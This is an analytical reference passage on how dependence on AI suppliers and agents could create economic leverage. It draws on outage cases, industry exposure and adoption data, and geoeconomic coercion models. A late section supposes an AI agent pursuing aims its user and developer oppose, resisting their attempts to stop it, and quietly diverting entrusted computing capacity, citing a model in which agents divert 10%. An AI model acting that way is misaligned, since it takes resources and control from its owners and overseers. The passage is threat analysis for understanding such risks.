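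The most recent interruption followed an order of 12 June 2026, in which the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Because the order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company switched both models off for every customer but kept its other models available, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). Access to the two models began to return on 1 July.

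*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 programmers who had used Fable 5 before the withdrawal and compared them with 8,908 who used the older Opus 4.8 and never Fable 5. Hua could see which models the programmers used because Anthropic's coding tool can label each proposed change to a project with the model that helped write it.

| | Fable 5 available (three days) | Withdrawn | Restored (first two weeks) |
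|---|---|---|---|
| Share of proposed changes that named Fable 5 | 82% | 1% | 27% |

During the withdrawal, 75% of the changes named Opus 4.8, which scores about 11 points lower than Fable 5 on a standard coding test. The programmers still proposed about as many changes per day as before Fable 5 came out (5.0 compared with 4.8). The share that projects accepted within a week was 1.4 points higher when Fable 5 was available, but the confidence interval (−1.4 to 4.3 points) includes zero. Hua therefore found no measurable loss of finished work.

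This measure could easily miss a real loss. Before Fable 5's release, projects had accepted 93% of these programmers' changes within a week, which left little room for improvement. In a sample that Hua checked, the programmer who wrote the change had also approved it in 95% of cases. If programmers spent longer correcting the older model's mistakes, neither figure would show it. Hua also studied only public projects, where a delay may do less harm than at a bank.

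The withdrawal was also easy to cope with. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days, so nobody had reorganised a business around it, and its closest substitute came from the same company and worked in the same tool. The programmers did not move most of their work back to Fable 5 in the two weeks after it returned, perhaps partly because of its price. A month after launch, it accounted for 6% of the use of Anthropic's models but 11% of the spending, according to billing data cited by the investor Tomasz Tunguz. The measured loss was small, as Fable 5's small share of sales would predict, but it does not show how much would be lost if every model became unavailable at once.

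No study seems to have measured anyone else's losses from the withdrawal, including those of Mythos 5 customers and companies outside the United States. Forkast reports that Chinese models handled 46% of the traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many developers' models, and American models handled 36%. But Chinese models are much cheaper, so these figures cannot show how many customers left because of the withdrawal.

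Foreign customers learned that the US government could cut off their access to American AI. Before June, US rules had not generally treated foreigners' remote use of American software as an export, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). A foreign company that had checked its AI supplier's reliability could therefore reasonably have ignored this risk.

### Which assumptions hold up

No single assumption about substitution fits all these cases. Assuming fixed proportions is nearly right when a hard-to-replace supplier fails and its customers have only months to adjust. Assuming easy substitution fits the loss of Fable 5, because a similar product was available the same afternoon. A supplier's share of sales was a reasonable guide to the effect of losing it for Fable 5, but a poor one for the American parts makers and Change Healthcare.

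Most of these interruptions were accidents, which show dependence but not whether anyone could exploit it. CrowdStrike's customers relied on its software, but if the company had threatened to crash their computers again unless they paid more, it would have faced lawsuits and they would have removed the software.

The attackers at Change Healthcare made a threat, and UnitedHealth's chief executive told Congress that the company had paid a ransom of $22 million. That is about a quarter of 1% of the $9 billion it lent to providers, so the damage from an interruption can be a very poor guide to how much the person who caused it can extract.

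## Which industries AI agents are entering

Agents can gain influence through an industry only if they do some of its work. Good statistics on where agents work do not exist yet, so researchers rely instead on exposure, which is the share of an industry's work that AI could do, and adoption, which is the industry's observed use of AI. The two measures can rank industries differently. Wholesale trade, for example, is among the most exposed industries in rich countries, but American wholesalers are less likely than the average business to use AI.

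### From tasks to industries

Most estimates of exposure start from O*NET, an American database that lists nearly 19,000 tasks and the occupations that perform them. Researchers rate whether AI could do or speed up each task. A widely used set of ratings, which Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024, counts a task as exposed if a language model would let people do it at least 50% faster. An occupation's exposure is the share of its tasks that pass this test, and an industry's exposure is a weighted average over its occupations:

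E_i = s_i1 e_1 + s_i2 e_2 + … + s_in e_n,

where e_1 is the exposure of the first occupation and s_i1 is its share of the industry's workforce or wage bill.

A company's measured exposure to AI can depend heavily on whether tasks are weighted by headcount or by wages. Suppose a logistics company employs 90 packers on $40,000 a year and 10 planners on $160,000, and AI could do 10% of the packers' tasks and 60% of the planners'. The company's exposure is 15% by headcount but 25% by wage bill, because the planners earn almost a third of the wages. The wage bill is the better guide to how much money automation could save, but neither figure measures control. An agent that took over the planners' exposed tasks would decide much of what the packers do, even though those tasks are only 6% of the company's work by headcount.

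*AI Meets Trade* (Filippucci, Gal and colleagues, 2026), a study by economists at the OECD and Harvard, uses the ratings by Eloundou and colleagues and weights occupations by employment. It finds the highest exposure in ICT services (52%), finance (48%), publishing and media (47%), professional services (45%) and telecommunications (43%). These figures assume the language models of 2023, so they probably understate what the agents of 2026 can do. Exposure for whole economies is 20–40%, rising to roughly 30–60% when the measure includes tasks that extra software built on the same models could speed up.

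### The Global Automation Atlas

The same task can be easy to automate in one country and impractical in another. Customs forms, for example, are good candidates for automation where shipping records are digital, but not where they are on paper. *Global Automation Atlas* (Garg, Crosta and Baier, 2026) therefore used a language model to assess 18,797 tasks separately for each of 124 economies. A task counts as exposed if existing technology could take over a meaningful part of it at acceptable quality and cost.

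The table gives the percentage of exposed tasks in selected industries. Its columns are groups of countries, from the poorest to the richest, and each figure is an average over the countries in the group.

| Industry | Low income | Lower-middle income | Upper-middle income | High income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Information services | 60 | 80 | 87 | 90 |
| Wholesale trade | 35 | 61 | 80 | 88 |
| Law and accounting | 40 | 68 | 82 | 88 |
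| Insurance and pensions | 26 | 56 | 75 | 86 |
| Computer programming | 43 | 66 | 75 | 81 |
| Chemicals | 18 | 49 | 72 | 79 |
| Financial services | 35 | 58 | 67 | 75 |
| Retail trade | 23 | 46 | 62 | 71 |
| Telecommunications | 24 | 46 | 60 | 70 |
| Warehousing | 16 | 38 | 58 | 70 |
| Electricity and gas | 13 | 31 | 46 | 53 |
| Health | 10 | 23 | 33 | 39 |
| Repair and installation | 2 | 9 | 18 | 27 |

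The columns do not show change over time, and a poor country will not necessarily move along its row as it grows richer. Exposure also does not mean full automation. In North America, 57% of all tasks are exposed, but technology could take over a large share of the task in only 17% of cases.

These figures are much higher than those in *AI Meets Trade*, partly because the Atlas covers robots and ordinary software as well as AI. This is why beverage making, at 94% in high-income countries, can score higher than computer programming. AI is central to more than 70% of exposed tasks in the richest countries but about 35% in the poorest.

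Some results look odd, such as head offices and consulting scoring 35% in high-income countries, below fishing at 51%. The averages weight every detailed activity within an industry equally, regardless of how many people it employs, and a language model helped assign tasks to industries. Differences of a few points between industries therefore mean little. The scores are still informative, since adding them to simpler measures improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 countries.

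### What businesses report

The most recent American figures come from a Census Bureau survey of whether businesses have used AI in the past two weeks. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that 25.0% of establishments now use it, and the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Another 28.2% expect to use it within six months.

The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports a national AI adoption rate of 19.8% in early May. Among broader sectors, the rate was 39.7% in information (which includes software publishing and telecommunications), 33.9% in finance and insurance, and about 14% in retail. Wholesale trade and manufacturing were also below the national average, according to Distribution Strategy's *Census Bureau Data Show Wholesale Trade Lagging National AI Adoption Rate* (2026). Both rank high on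 exposure in the Atlas, so the feasibility of automation is a poor guide to which sectors have adopted AI so far. Most businesses that don't use AI say it does not apply to their operations, according to Garcia Luna's *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* (2026).

Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on the survey question. In November 2025, the Census Bureau stopped asking about AI used to produce goods or services and started asking about AI in any business function, so older figures are not comparable. Using the new question, the Federal Reserve (2026) put adoption at about 18% of firms at the end of 2025. TechInformed reports that other surveys in the same comparison found that 41% of workers used generative AI for work and that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that had adopted AI. Part of the gap exists because large firms are more likely to adopt AI, and part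 because executives answering a survey may not know how employees use chatbots.

What businesses use AI for matters more for control. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, analysed about 117,000 responses to a supplement to the Census survey. Among businesses that used AI, 52% used it in sales and marketing, 45% in strategy and business development, and 41% in IT. They were least likely to use it in distribution, production and sourcing, the functions through which an agent could delay a delivery, stop a machine or drop a supplier.

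Most of this use also leaves people doing the work. Two-thirds of the businesses using AI said that it only helped workers with their tasks, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that AI had led to job cuts at 2% of firms. A 25% adoption rate is weak evidence of how widely agents are used, because it counts a bakery that used a chatbot to write one advertisement the same as a bank whose agents approve loans. Only about 10% of the businesses contacted for the survey responded, so the percentages could be off if AI users were more or less willing than others to answer.

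### How much agents do on their own

Usage records from AI companies come closer to measuring what agents do. Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with its coding agent, Claude Code, and with its API, which lets other companies' software use its models. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the tool calls agents made through the API, according to The Decoder. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending an email. Customer service, sales, finance and e-commerce each accounted for no more than a few percent.

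A human was involved in some way in 73% of the tool calls, according to an unofficial summary on jc-aiwiki, and 0.8% of the calls were irreversible. Involvement doesn't necessarily mean approving each step, since a person might only set the task and read the result. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, from learn-anthropic, reports that Claude Code users let the agent act without asking for any approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share rose as they gained experience.

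Human supervision was decreasing at the time. Among Anthropic's own staff, average human interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Later data from Anthropic show people using Claude Code for more complete jobs over seven months. They spent less time on debugging and more on running programs, analysing data and writing documents.

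Half of agents' actions are in software engineering, which is an activity rather than an industry. Banks, hospitals and electric utilities all employ programmers, so the software industry's share of agents' actions may be less than half. A coding agent at a utility could affect the grid through the programs it writes, even if no agent dispatches power. The usage data don't show how often this happens.

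In September 2025, Anthropic classified 77% of business use through the API as automation, compared with about 50% of use on its Claude.ai website. Automation here means the user hands the model a task instead of working through it together. It does not mean the model then acted without approval. The automation share in the API data fell sharply over the next few months, which PPC Land attributes to a change in how workflows were classified. The same article mentions automated trading and market operations, including monitoring positions and proposing investments, as work in which a human is largely absent from individual interactions.

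Companies may also limit what agents can do. In a survey that PYMNTS reported, every wholesale firm said it would give an agent only look-up access. Such an agent could check whether a warehouse has a part in stock, but it couldn't order one. So an industry can use AI widely without giving agents any power over its purchases or deliveries.

No official source measures delegation to agents by industry. *The Agentic Economy* (Gondauri and Batiashvili, 2026) notes that comparable data on delegated tasks and human overrides are not yet available globally. Anthropic's figures are the best available, but they cover only its own customers, and much of the data is a year old.

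### Whose work the usage data describe

Data from a single AI company depend on who its customers are. People in computer and mathematical occupations generate 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of enterprise conversations, but they make up only 3.4% of American employment. Yin and Ogut (2026), in *Who Uses AI?*, examined what this does to research that treats conversations as a measure of exposure. They express the problem as

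measured exposure = ψ × true exposure + other errors,

where ψ is an occupation's share of conversations divided by its share of employment. For computer occupations, ψ is about 15 in the enterprise data. For food preparation workers, who hold 8.8% of jobs but generate 0.7% of conversations, it is about 0.08. Collecting more conversations from the same users makes these figures more precise without making them more representative.

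Yin and Ogut then estimated the effect of AI on employment from the records of 13.1 million people, using ten versions of the exposure measure. The versions differed only in the source of their conversations, which came from Microsoft Copilot and different releases of Anthropic's data, but the estimated effect varied by a factor of up to 1.9. More exposed occupations lost employment after ChatGPT's release when the measure used Anthropic's consumer data, but gained employment when it used Anthropic's enterprise data.

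When Yin and Ogut reweighted the conversations to match the American workforce, the estimates shrank by 42% for Copilot and by 93% for Anthropic's data. The reweighting corrects for which occupations use AI but not for which tasks they use it for, so the new estimates could still be wrong. The ranking of industries has the same weakness. Software would look like the centre of agent activity in Anthropic's records partly because Anthropic sells so much to programmers.

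### AI in the national accounts

The American national accounts, including the input-output tables, have no separate entry for AI, according to Highfill and Samuels (2026) in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts*. Businesses may get AI free or as part of another product, and rapid improvements in quality make its price hard to measure.

Highfill and Samuels therefore looked for indirect evidence. They used Census surveys to identify the quarter of sectors with the highest AI use, then checked whether growth in those sectors changed relative to the others. In their baseline, which compares growth up to 2021 with growth in 2022 and 2023, AI is associated with higher productivity, lower use of inputs, and a shift towards younger and less educated workers. An alternative specification, which dates the spread of AI differently, gives less robust results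 but also suggests that AI saves labour.

The disagreement is not surprising, because the baseline has only two years of data after AI became prominent and the high-use group contains just five sectors. Finance was in that group in 2018, but education had replaced it by 2022. Finance could have dropped out even if its AI use did not fall, because the threshold for the group rose from 3.8% to 7.1% of companies. The surveys also became less informative about AI use, as the share of companies that did not know whether they used it rose from 6.7% in 2018 to 24.6% in 2022.

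If AI reduces the inputs industries need, it will also weaken their backward linkages. The baseline result agrees with Yang and Wang's finding that Chinese industries needed slightly fewer inputs where more AI innovation reached them. But the evidence is too fragile to justify updating the coefficients in an input-output table.

### How gains from AI spread through the tables

*AI Meets Trade* is the most complete attempt so far to connect AI exposure with input-output linkages. It first estimates how much more productive each industry will become:

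productivity gain = gain per task × exposure × increase in adoption.

Filippucci and colleagues set the gain per task at 30%, based on experiments in which workers used AI. If half of an industry's tasks are exposed to AI and adoption rises by 40 percentage points, productivity rises by 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40, or 6%. They project ten-year productivity gains ranging from about 1% in manual industries such as agriculture and fishing to more than 10% in finance, telecommunications, and IT and professional services.

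These gains then enter a model of 45 industries in 76 countries, based on the OECD's input-output tables for 2019. More productive industries lower their prices, which reduces their customers' costs, and those customers then lower their own prices. Filippucci and colleagues use the Leontief inverse to trace how much of each industry's gain reaches consumers in each country.

In the central scenario, AI use spreads as fast as computers and the internet did, and real income per person grows by an extra 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points a year, depending on the country. The range is 0.03 to 0.4 points with slow adoption and less capable AI, and 0.2 to 1.2 points with fast adoption. Countries with big financial and digital sectors, such as the United States, Switzerland and Luxembourg, gain the most. Cheaper imports account for up to half of the gain in Central and Eastern Europe, and even more in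 some Latin American countries.

A country cannot get most of these benefits by waiting for others to adopt AI. If a typical OECD country used no AI while every other country did, its income growth would rise by only about 0.03 points a year. It would still pay less for imports, but its exporters would lose customers to more productive foreign rivals.

The adoption figures are a weak point. Filippucci and colleagues count only intensive use in core business functions, which they put at about 4% of firms across the OECD. For countries without suitable surveys, they predict adoption from infrastructure, skills and innovation. This gives a rate of 0.04% for India, where other surveys suggest about 9.3%, so they model both rates. Their forecasts also assume that adoption rises by the same number of percentage points in every industry, so the forecasts cannot show which industries will adopt AI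 fastest.

The model helps show how widely the savings could spread, but it is of little use for measuring leverage. It assumes that firms pass their savings on to customers and that AI developers compete enough to keep their own prices low. If the company controlling an industry's agents kept the savings, customers would gain nothing. Price increases could then spread through the same linkages, as in Dietzenbacher's interpretation of the Ghosh model.

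### Comparing exposure with dependence

The following comparison of industries' AI exposure with other industries' dependence on them is original to this reference. It uses the Atlas's figures for high-income countries, the losses of value added that Dietzenbacher and Lahr calculated by hypothetically removing American industries, and the ratings of British inputs that Pichler and colleagues collected. The last column shows how many of 55 industries analysts thought could not operate for two months without the input.

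| Industry | Exposed tasks | Loss from extraction | Industries for which it is critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity and gas | 53% | 2.7% | 31 |
| Telecommunications | 70% | 4.0% | 26 |
| Chemicals | 79% | | 21 |
| Repair and installation | 27% | | 17 |
| IT services | 81% | 1.4% | 16 |
| Finance, excluding insurance | 75% | 5.2% | 10 |
| Retail trade | 71% | 9.7% | 2 |
| Real estate | 69% | | 1 |

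The categories match only roughly. The extraction losses are for utilities, broadcasting and telecommunications, computer systems design, and banks, and include each industry's own value added. They date from 2006, and the British ratings from 2020.

The count of critical uses combines forward linkage with replaceability because it depends on both how many industries use a product and whether they could manage without it. Published forward linkages are hard to compare because they come from different countries and use different industry classifications, but utilities in Malta and petrochemicals in the United States both rank high, which is consistent with the ratings.

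A simple way to combine the columns is to multiply exposure by a measure of dependence. An industry then scores highly only if automation could take over much of its work and others depend on it. For the five industries with complete data, the rankings are:

| Rank | Exposure alone | Exposure × extraction loss | Exposure × critical uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | IT services | Retail trade (6.9) | Telecommunications (18) |
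| 2 | Finance | Finance (3.9) | Electricity and gas (16) |
| 3 | Retail trade | Telecommunications (2.8) | IT services (13) |
| 4 | Telecommunications | Electricity and gas (1.4) | Finance (8) |
| 5 | Electricity and gas | IT services (1.1) | Retail trade (1) |

Retail ranks first on one measure of dependence and last on another. The ranking by critical uses is more relevant to a threat to withhold supplies, because the extraction measure assumes that imports replace the lost supplies and mostly reflects an industry's size.

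Even if agents could do every task in retail, its score would rise only to 2, so errors in the exposure figures cannot explain its low rank. Finance would reach 10 at most, below IT services. The order of the top three is much less certain, because a different exposure estimate for electricity, or a few different answers from the analysts, could put electricity ahead of telecommunications. Chemicals would score 17 if agents could do every task there, but much of the automation in chemical plants comes from robots and conventional control systems that involve no agent.

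Digital industries do better when the score uses AI adoption instead of exposure. IT scores about 10 if 60% of its firms use AI, and telecommunications scores about the same if its adoption rate matches the information sector's average of 39.7%. Finance scores 3 and retail less than 1. Electricity would score higher than all of them if more than about a third of utilities used AI, although using AI for billing would give agents no control over the power supply.

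A product can be "replaceable" because buyers can switch suppliers or because they can do without it, and the choice of meaning can reverse an industry's position. In *AI Meets Trade*, buyers switch easily between different countries' energy products but less easily between different countries' IT or financial services. The British analysts judged whether a business could do without the product, and by that test electricity is much harder to replace than finance. Both can be right, because a factory can use electricity from any power station but stops if it gets none. A bank's customers may find it hard to change banks, yet many could postpone a new loan for two months. An agent at one of many competing power stations therefore has little influence, while an agent that runs the only grid connecting them could have a great deal.

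Wholesale trade has 88% exposure and below-average adoption. Its size in the input-output tables understates the value of the goods it handles because statisticians count only a wholesaler's margin as output. A company that buys medicines for $100 and sells them for $110 is recorded as producing $10. An agent that decided which pharmacies received those medicines would control goods worth about ten times the recorded output.

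Law and accounting are just as exposed as wholesale, and professional services have one of the highest adoption rates. But clients can usually hire another firm or postpone the work, so an interruption would probably do less immediate damage than one in telecommunications.

Health care sells almost entirely to patients and the public programmes that pay for their care, so it scores low on any measure of supply to other industries. A ranking based on production would therefore give it low priority, even though an interruption could kill people within hours.

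## When an important industry gives its controller leverage

Telecommunications and electricity rank high on both AI exposure and how much other industries depend on them. Neither measure shows whether the people or agents running those industries could demand something in return for continued supply. Economists have studied such demands mainly between states, which threaten to cut one another off from gas, chips and payment systems. Their work includes a formal model of leverage that uses input-output tables.

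### The gap between access and exclusion

Before Albert Hirschman used linkages to plan investment in poor countries, he wrote *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), which examines how Nazi Germany arranged its trade to gain leverage over its neighbours. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) summarises his argument that trade can benefit both sides unequally, and that this inequality creates power. If a small country sells half its exports to Germany, but those goods make up only 2% of German imports, ending the trade would hurt both countries but cause a crisis only in the smaller one.

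Hirschman advised small countries to spread their trade among many partners, and devised an index to measure how well they did so. The index is the sum of the squares of the partners' shares of the country's trade. A country with four equal partners scores 0.25, while one that does 60% of its trade with one partner and 20% with each of two others scores 0.44. Economists now use the index mostly for companies' market shares.

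Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*, turn the idea into a model. A dominant state, which they call a hegemon, gives foreign firms a choice. They can comply with its demands and keep access to the inputs it controls, or refuse and manage without them. The hegemon's power over a firm is

power = log V(access) − log V(exclusion),

where V is what the firm's business is worth in each case, before the cost of complying.

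If a firm is worth 100 with access and 80 without, it will accept any demand that lowers its value by less than 20. The demand could be a payment, a promise to stop dealing with a rival country, or a political concession. Power in this sense is the most the hegemon can get, and does not predict whether it will make a demand.

The most a controller can extract depends on the target's own loss. If exclusion would cost a firm 20 and its customers 200, the firm still has no reason to give up more than 20, unless the customers can make it pay for their losses. This may partly explain why the attackers who hit Change Healthcare received only $22 million for an interruption that held up billions of dollars in payments to hospitals.

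A controller can widen the gap by making access more valuable or exclusion worse, and low prices can do both. Clayton and colleagues point out that China may gain power by subsidising its exports, because cheap goods discourage other countries from building factories. A cheap AI agent could similarly discourage firms from developing rival software or keeping the staff who used to do the work.

### Threats that cover several inputs

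A hegemon can threaten to withdraw several inputs at once. Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026), in *A Framework for Geoeconomics*, model such joint threats with buyers who receive goods before paying. In their model, a supplier can respond to a buyer who doesn't pay only by refusing to sell to it again, so the supplier will deliver no more on credit than the buyer would lose by being cut off.

Suppose a factory buys two similar inputs from different suppliers. Losing one would cost it 2, because the other is a good substitute, but losing both would cost it 20. Alone, each supplier can safely deliver goods worth 2 on credit. If both promise to cut off the factory if it cheats either one, they can safely deliver goods worth 20 in total. The factory gains from the larger orders, and the hegemon that arranged the joint threat can demand part of that gain.

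Joint threats add nothing if either input is indispensable. If losing one input costs the factory 20 and losing both also costs 20, the suppliers can deliver 20 on credit with or without the joint threat. Coordination matters most when the inputs are substitutes. Clayton and colleagues give the example of natural gas, where controlling one source achieves little because buyers can turn to another, but controlling all of them is very valuable. Hypothetical extraction gives the opposite result, because the loss from removing two industries together is always smaller than the sum of the losses from removing each one.

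A joint threat can combine dissimilar inputs. China's Belt and Road Initiative offers poorer countries loans, infrastructure and manufactured goods as a package, so a government that defaults on a loan risks losing the goods as well.

Clayton and colleagues call an industry strategic in two senses. An industry gives a hegemon *Micro-Power* if it is useful for making threats, which requires many buyers who gain a lot from its product and lack good substitutes. It gives a hegemon *Macro-Power* if changing what the industry does would shift the rest of the economy in the hegemon's favour. Research and information technology are plausible sources of Macro-Power because their effects spread widely to other industries.

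American pressure on European countries to stop using Huawei's 5G equipment illustrates Macro-Power. A telecommunications technology becomes more useful as more people adopt it, so each customer that gave up Huawei made it less attractive to others, including countries that the United States could not pressure directly. Each target considers only its own loss from complying, not this wider effect. The hegemon can therefore bring about a large change in the world economy with only enough pressure to outweigh the targets' small individual losses.

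The analysts' ratings of critical inputs come close to measuring an industry's potential for Micro-Power. Macro-Power depends on how a change spreads, which the model tracks with a generalised Leontief inverse that includes effects on prices and productivity. An agent could have Macro-Power without being able to stop anything essential. For example, a developer could require every firm using its purchasing agent to adopt the same payment system. Each firm might find the change trivial, but the combined effect could drive rival payment systems out of business.

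### How much of an input one party must control

Clayton and colleagues estimate power by combining spending shares with elasticities of substitution. The OECD's input-output tables and trade statistics show how much a country spends on each type of input, how much of that spending goes abroad, and what share of the foreign part a hegemon controls.

The core of the measure is the price of a basket of foreign inputs. With an elasticity of substitution σ between suppliers, the price P of the basket satisfies

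P^(1−σ) = a₁p₁^(1−σ) + a₂p₂^(1−σ) + …,

where p₁ is the first supplier's price and a₁ reflects how useful its product is. Each supplier's term, divided by the total, equals its share of spending. Withholding a share ω therefore leaves 1 − ω of the total, and solving for the price gives

new price ÷ old price = (1/(1−ω))^(1/(σ−1)).

Clayton and colleagues set σ at 6 for goods and non-financial services, and at 1.78 for finance, where good alternatives are harder to find. The table shows how many times more expensive the basket becomes. The last column applies the full measure to an imaginary country that devotes 5% of its total spending to finance and buys a fifth of its financial services abroad.

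| Share of the foreign basket withheld | Price rise if σ = 6 | Price rise if σ = 1.78 | Loss of profits from losing finance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.15 times | 2.4 times | 4% |
| 85% | 1.46 times | 11 times | 10% |
| 90% | 1.58 times | 19 times | 13% |
| 95% | 1.82 times | 47 times | 17% |
| 99% | 2.5 times | 370 times | 26% |

Power rises faster as control approaches 100%. Going from 50% to 85% control of foreign finance costs the imaginary country about another 6% of profits, and so does going from 85% to 95%. The losses are far smaller than the price rises alone would imply, because the country can still use its own banks. Profits are about a fifth of national income in the model, so even the 26% loss would lower income by only about 5%.

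Clayton and colleagues conclude that an alternative supplier with just 10% of the market lets a medium-sized economy withstand much of a hegemon's coercion. In the example, the hegemon's power halves when the alternative's share grows from 1% to 10%. The hegemon keeps most of its remaining power when that share grows from 10% to 15%, so the first few percentage points of diversification are the most useful.

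After invading Crimea in 2014, Russia developed its own payment system and connected to Chinese ones. Clayton and colleagues think this helps explain why the financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect. Russia also earned large revenues from oil and gas exports, so its case cannot show how much the payment systems contributed.

### American finance and Chinese manufacturing

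Using data for 2019, Clayton and colleagues find that almost all of China's power comes from goods. Finance contributes significantly only to its power over Singapore. Finance is an important source of American power, even though most countries spend little on it. A coalition of the United States and its allies, including the euro area, Britain and Japan, often controls more than 80% or 90% of the financial services that other countries import.

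The British analysts rated finance as less important, but they did not consider who controls the supply. The broad finance category also combines loans, which can often wait, with payments, which usually can't. An AI agent that approved loans would therefore have much less leverage than one that ran a payment system.

The measure assumes buyers have time to find other suppliers, so it understates the damage in the first weeks. It also assumes each target is too small to affect world prices, and it leaves out indirect dependence, such as Chinese parts in goods that Vietnam exports. *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026) addresses the last problem by calculating power between countries from the full world input-output network. Broad categories can also hide chokepoints. For example, China's share of all manufactured imports is a poor measure of its control of rare earths.

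Evidence on threats is also harder to collect than evidence on accidents, because a target that complies never suffers the interruption. Clayton and colleagues have started to collect it by using language models to search company earnings calls for discussion of threats. They also conclude that most threats are weak and most industries are not strategic, either because the hegemon controls too little of the supply or because the target can find substitutes. *How Vulnerable is India's Economy to Foreign Sanctions?* (2026), which builds on extraction methods, cautions that dependence in a network does not necessarily mean risk.

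### What would have to be true of AI agents

No study seems to have applied this theory to AI agents, so the following is inference. A hegemon can order its companies to stop selling, coordinate the order across industries, and keep it in force for years. Agents running an industry would need similar abilities to have comparable leverage.

AI agents would need authority over an important industry's supply to gain leverage from it. An agent that releases shipments could withhold them, provided that nobody can easily override it, but an agent with only look-up access has nothing to withhold. This authority may depend partly on law. Zhang and Xu (2026) ask in *Delegation Rights* whether account holders may let an automated agent use their accounts for them. If platforms may refuse such agents, they can limit what an agent does even when its user has approved the action.

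Agents at different firms would also need a common controller or a common aim. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, cites figures showing that three providers received 88% of business spending on access to AI models in late 2025, and the largest received 40%. Nobody knows the elasticity of substitution between AI models, so the estimates here use the two values that Clayton and colleagues use for other products. At an elasticity of 6, the cost of the basket would rise by a factor of 1.1 if the largest provider withdrew and 1.5 if all three withdrew together. At an elasticity of 1.78, the factors would be 1.9 and 15. A party that could direct all three providers would therefore have far more leverage than any one of them.

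Similar agents do not automatically coordinate. In experiments in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), agents that received the same information tended to crowd into the same options and leave other capacity idle. Groups completed more jobs when each agent received a different number, which helped them spread out, and fewer when all received the same number. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) expects agents to be able to form organisations without people, but describes current models as still fairly poor at coordinating. A developer shared by all the agents could coordinate them by instructing each one, so central control is a more plausible route to joint threats than spontaneous cooperation.

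A threat must also be credible, meaning the target believes that the controller would stop supply if refused and continue it if obeyed. A developer that cut off a major customer would lose revenue and frighten other customers into looking for alternatives. Users would probably remove an agent that made demands on its own behalf, so its threat would be credible only if removing it were slow or very damaging.

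These costs give a powerful controller a reason to hold back. Clayton and colleagues show that a hegemon can gain by committing to limited demands, because other countries then have less reason to build alternatives. If an AI supplier makes no threats, that is therefore weak evidence that it has no leverage, since it could equally be avoiding threats to keep its customers dependent.

Finally, customers must be unable to replace the agents quickly, which depends on spare capacity, retained skills and the time it takes to switch. The formula for the price rise assumes that the remaining suppliers can serve everyone at their old prices. If a provider with 85% of the market stopped, the others would have to expand more than sixfold. Computing capacity cannot grow that much in a week, so the formula probably understates short-run leverage for AI services.

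### Who would hold the leverage

Suppose one wholesaler supplies most of a country's pharmacies, and an agent built on an outside developer's model decides which pharmacies receive which medicines. If deliveries stopped, the harm to the pharmacies would be the same whoever was responsible. But the wholesaler, the developer, the state and the agent might each be able to make demands, and each would face different limits.

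Pharmacies depended on the wholesaler before it used AI, so it already had leverage. The agent may make that leverage easier to use, for example by estimating how much each pharmacy would pay to avoid a delay. But the wholesaler remains an ordinary company, and a court can still act against its licence, assets and managers.

The developer has leverage over the wholesaler, not over the medicines themselves, so the wholesaler's own loss limits what the developer can demand. The developer's position becomes much stronger if rival wholesalers use the same model, since none of them could then take over the deliveries. An anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts' views, worried about a similar outcome, in which people delegate more and more decisions to tools owned by the two leading AI companies and so increase those companies' influence.

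A state can give orders to every developer within its jurisdiction, including competitors that would never agree on a joint threat. States also ordered the two deliberate interruptions of AI services described earlier, Italy's ban on ChatGPT and the withdrawal of Fable 5. Neither government was demanding concessions from the customers who lost access, but the Fable 5 withdrawal showed that one government's order can cut off users around the world from a model within days.

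Of the possible holders of this leverage, the agent itself is the least certain. It would have to pursue something that neither its user nor its developer wanted, and keep control while they tried to stop it. It might also gain more by acting quietly than by making threats. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models agents that divert part of the AI capacity their owners entrust to them, and whose choices affect the probability of losing capacity. One illustration assumes that agents divert 10% at the start. The model shows how agents could take resources without threatening anyone.

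These forms of leverage overlap, so adding them would count the same dependence several times. The state may control the developer, which may control the wholesaler's agent, but their leverage all comes from the ability to interrupt the same supply of medicines.

### Influence without threats

Agents can change what other firms do without withholding anything. An agent that raises prices shifts costs to its customers and to their customers, as in the price interpretation of the Ghosh model. An agent that does a company's purchasing decides which suppliers grow.

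*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026) simulated a freight market in which language models chose carriers for companies shipping goods. On the first day, the agents overwhelmingly chose the same carriers. Whether this agreement lasted depended on the market's rules, because prices, capacities and ratings responded to the agents' choices. Concentration caused by purchasing agents may last longer in digital industries than in freight, because a software company can serve almost any number of customers, while a carrier has to turn business away once its trucks are full.

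Agents can also favour the same option because of how a shared system presents it. In the simulated loan market of *Shared AI Decision Interfaces and Credit Allocation in a Simulated Lending Market* (2026), when every agent saw the same menu, borrowing shifted towards whichever action was listed first. Whoever wrote the menu could therefore influence the market without controlling any of the models.

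Information is another source of influence. *Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) cites the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, who argue that whoever controls a network's hubs can deny others access and also observe what passes through them. A developer whose agents negotiate for both buyers and sellers could learn what terms each side would accept, if its contracts and systems let it see their data.

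### When many agents act alike

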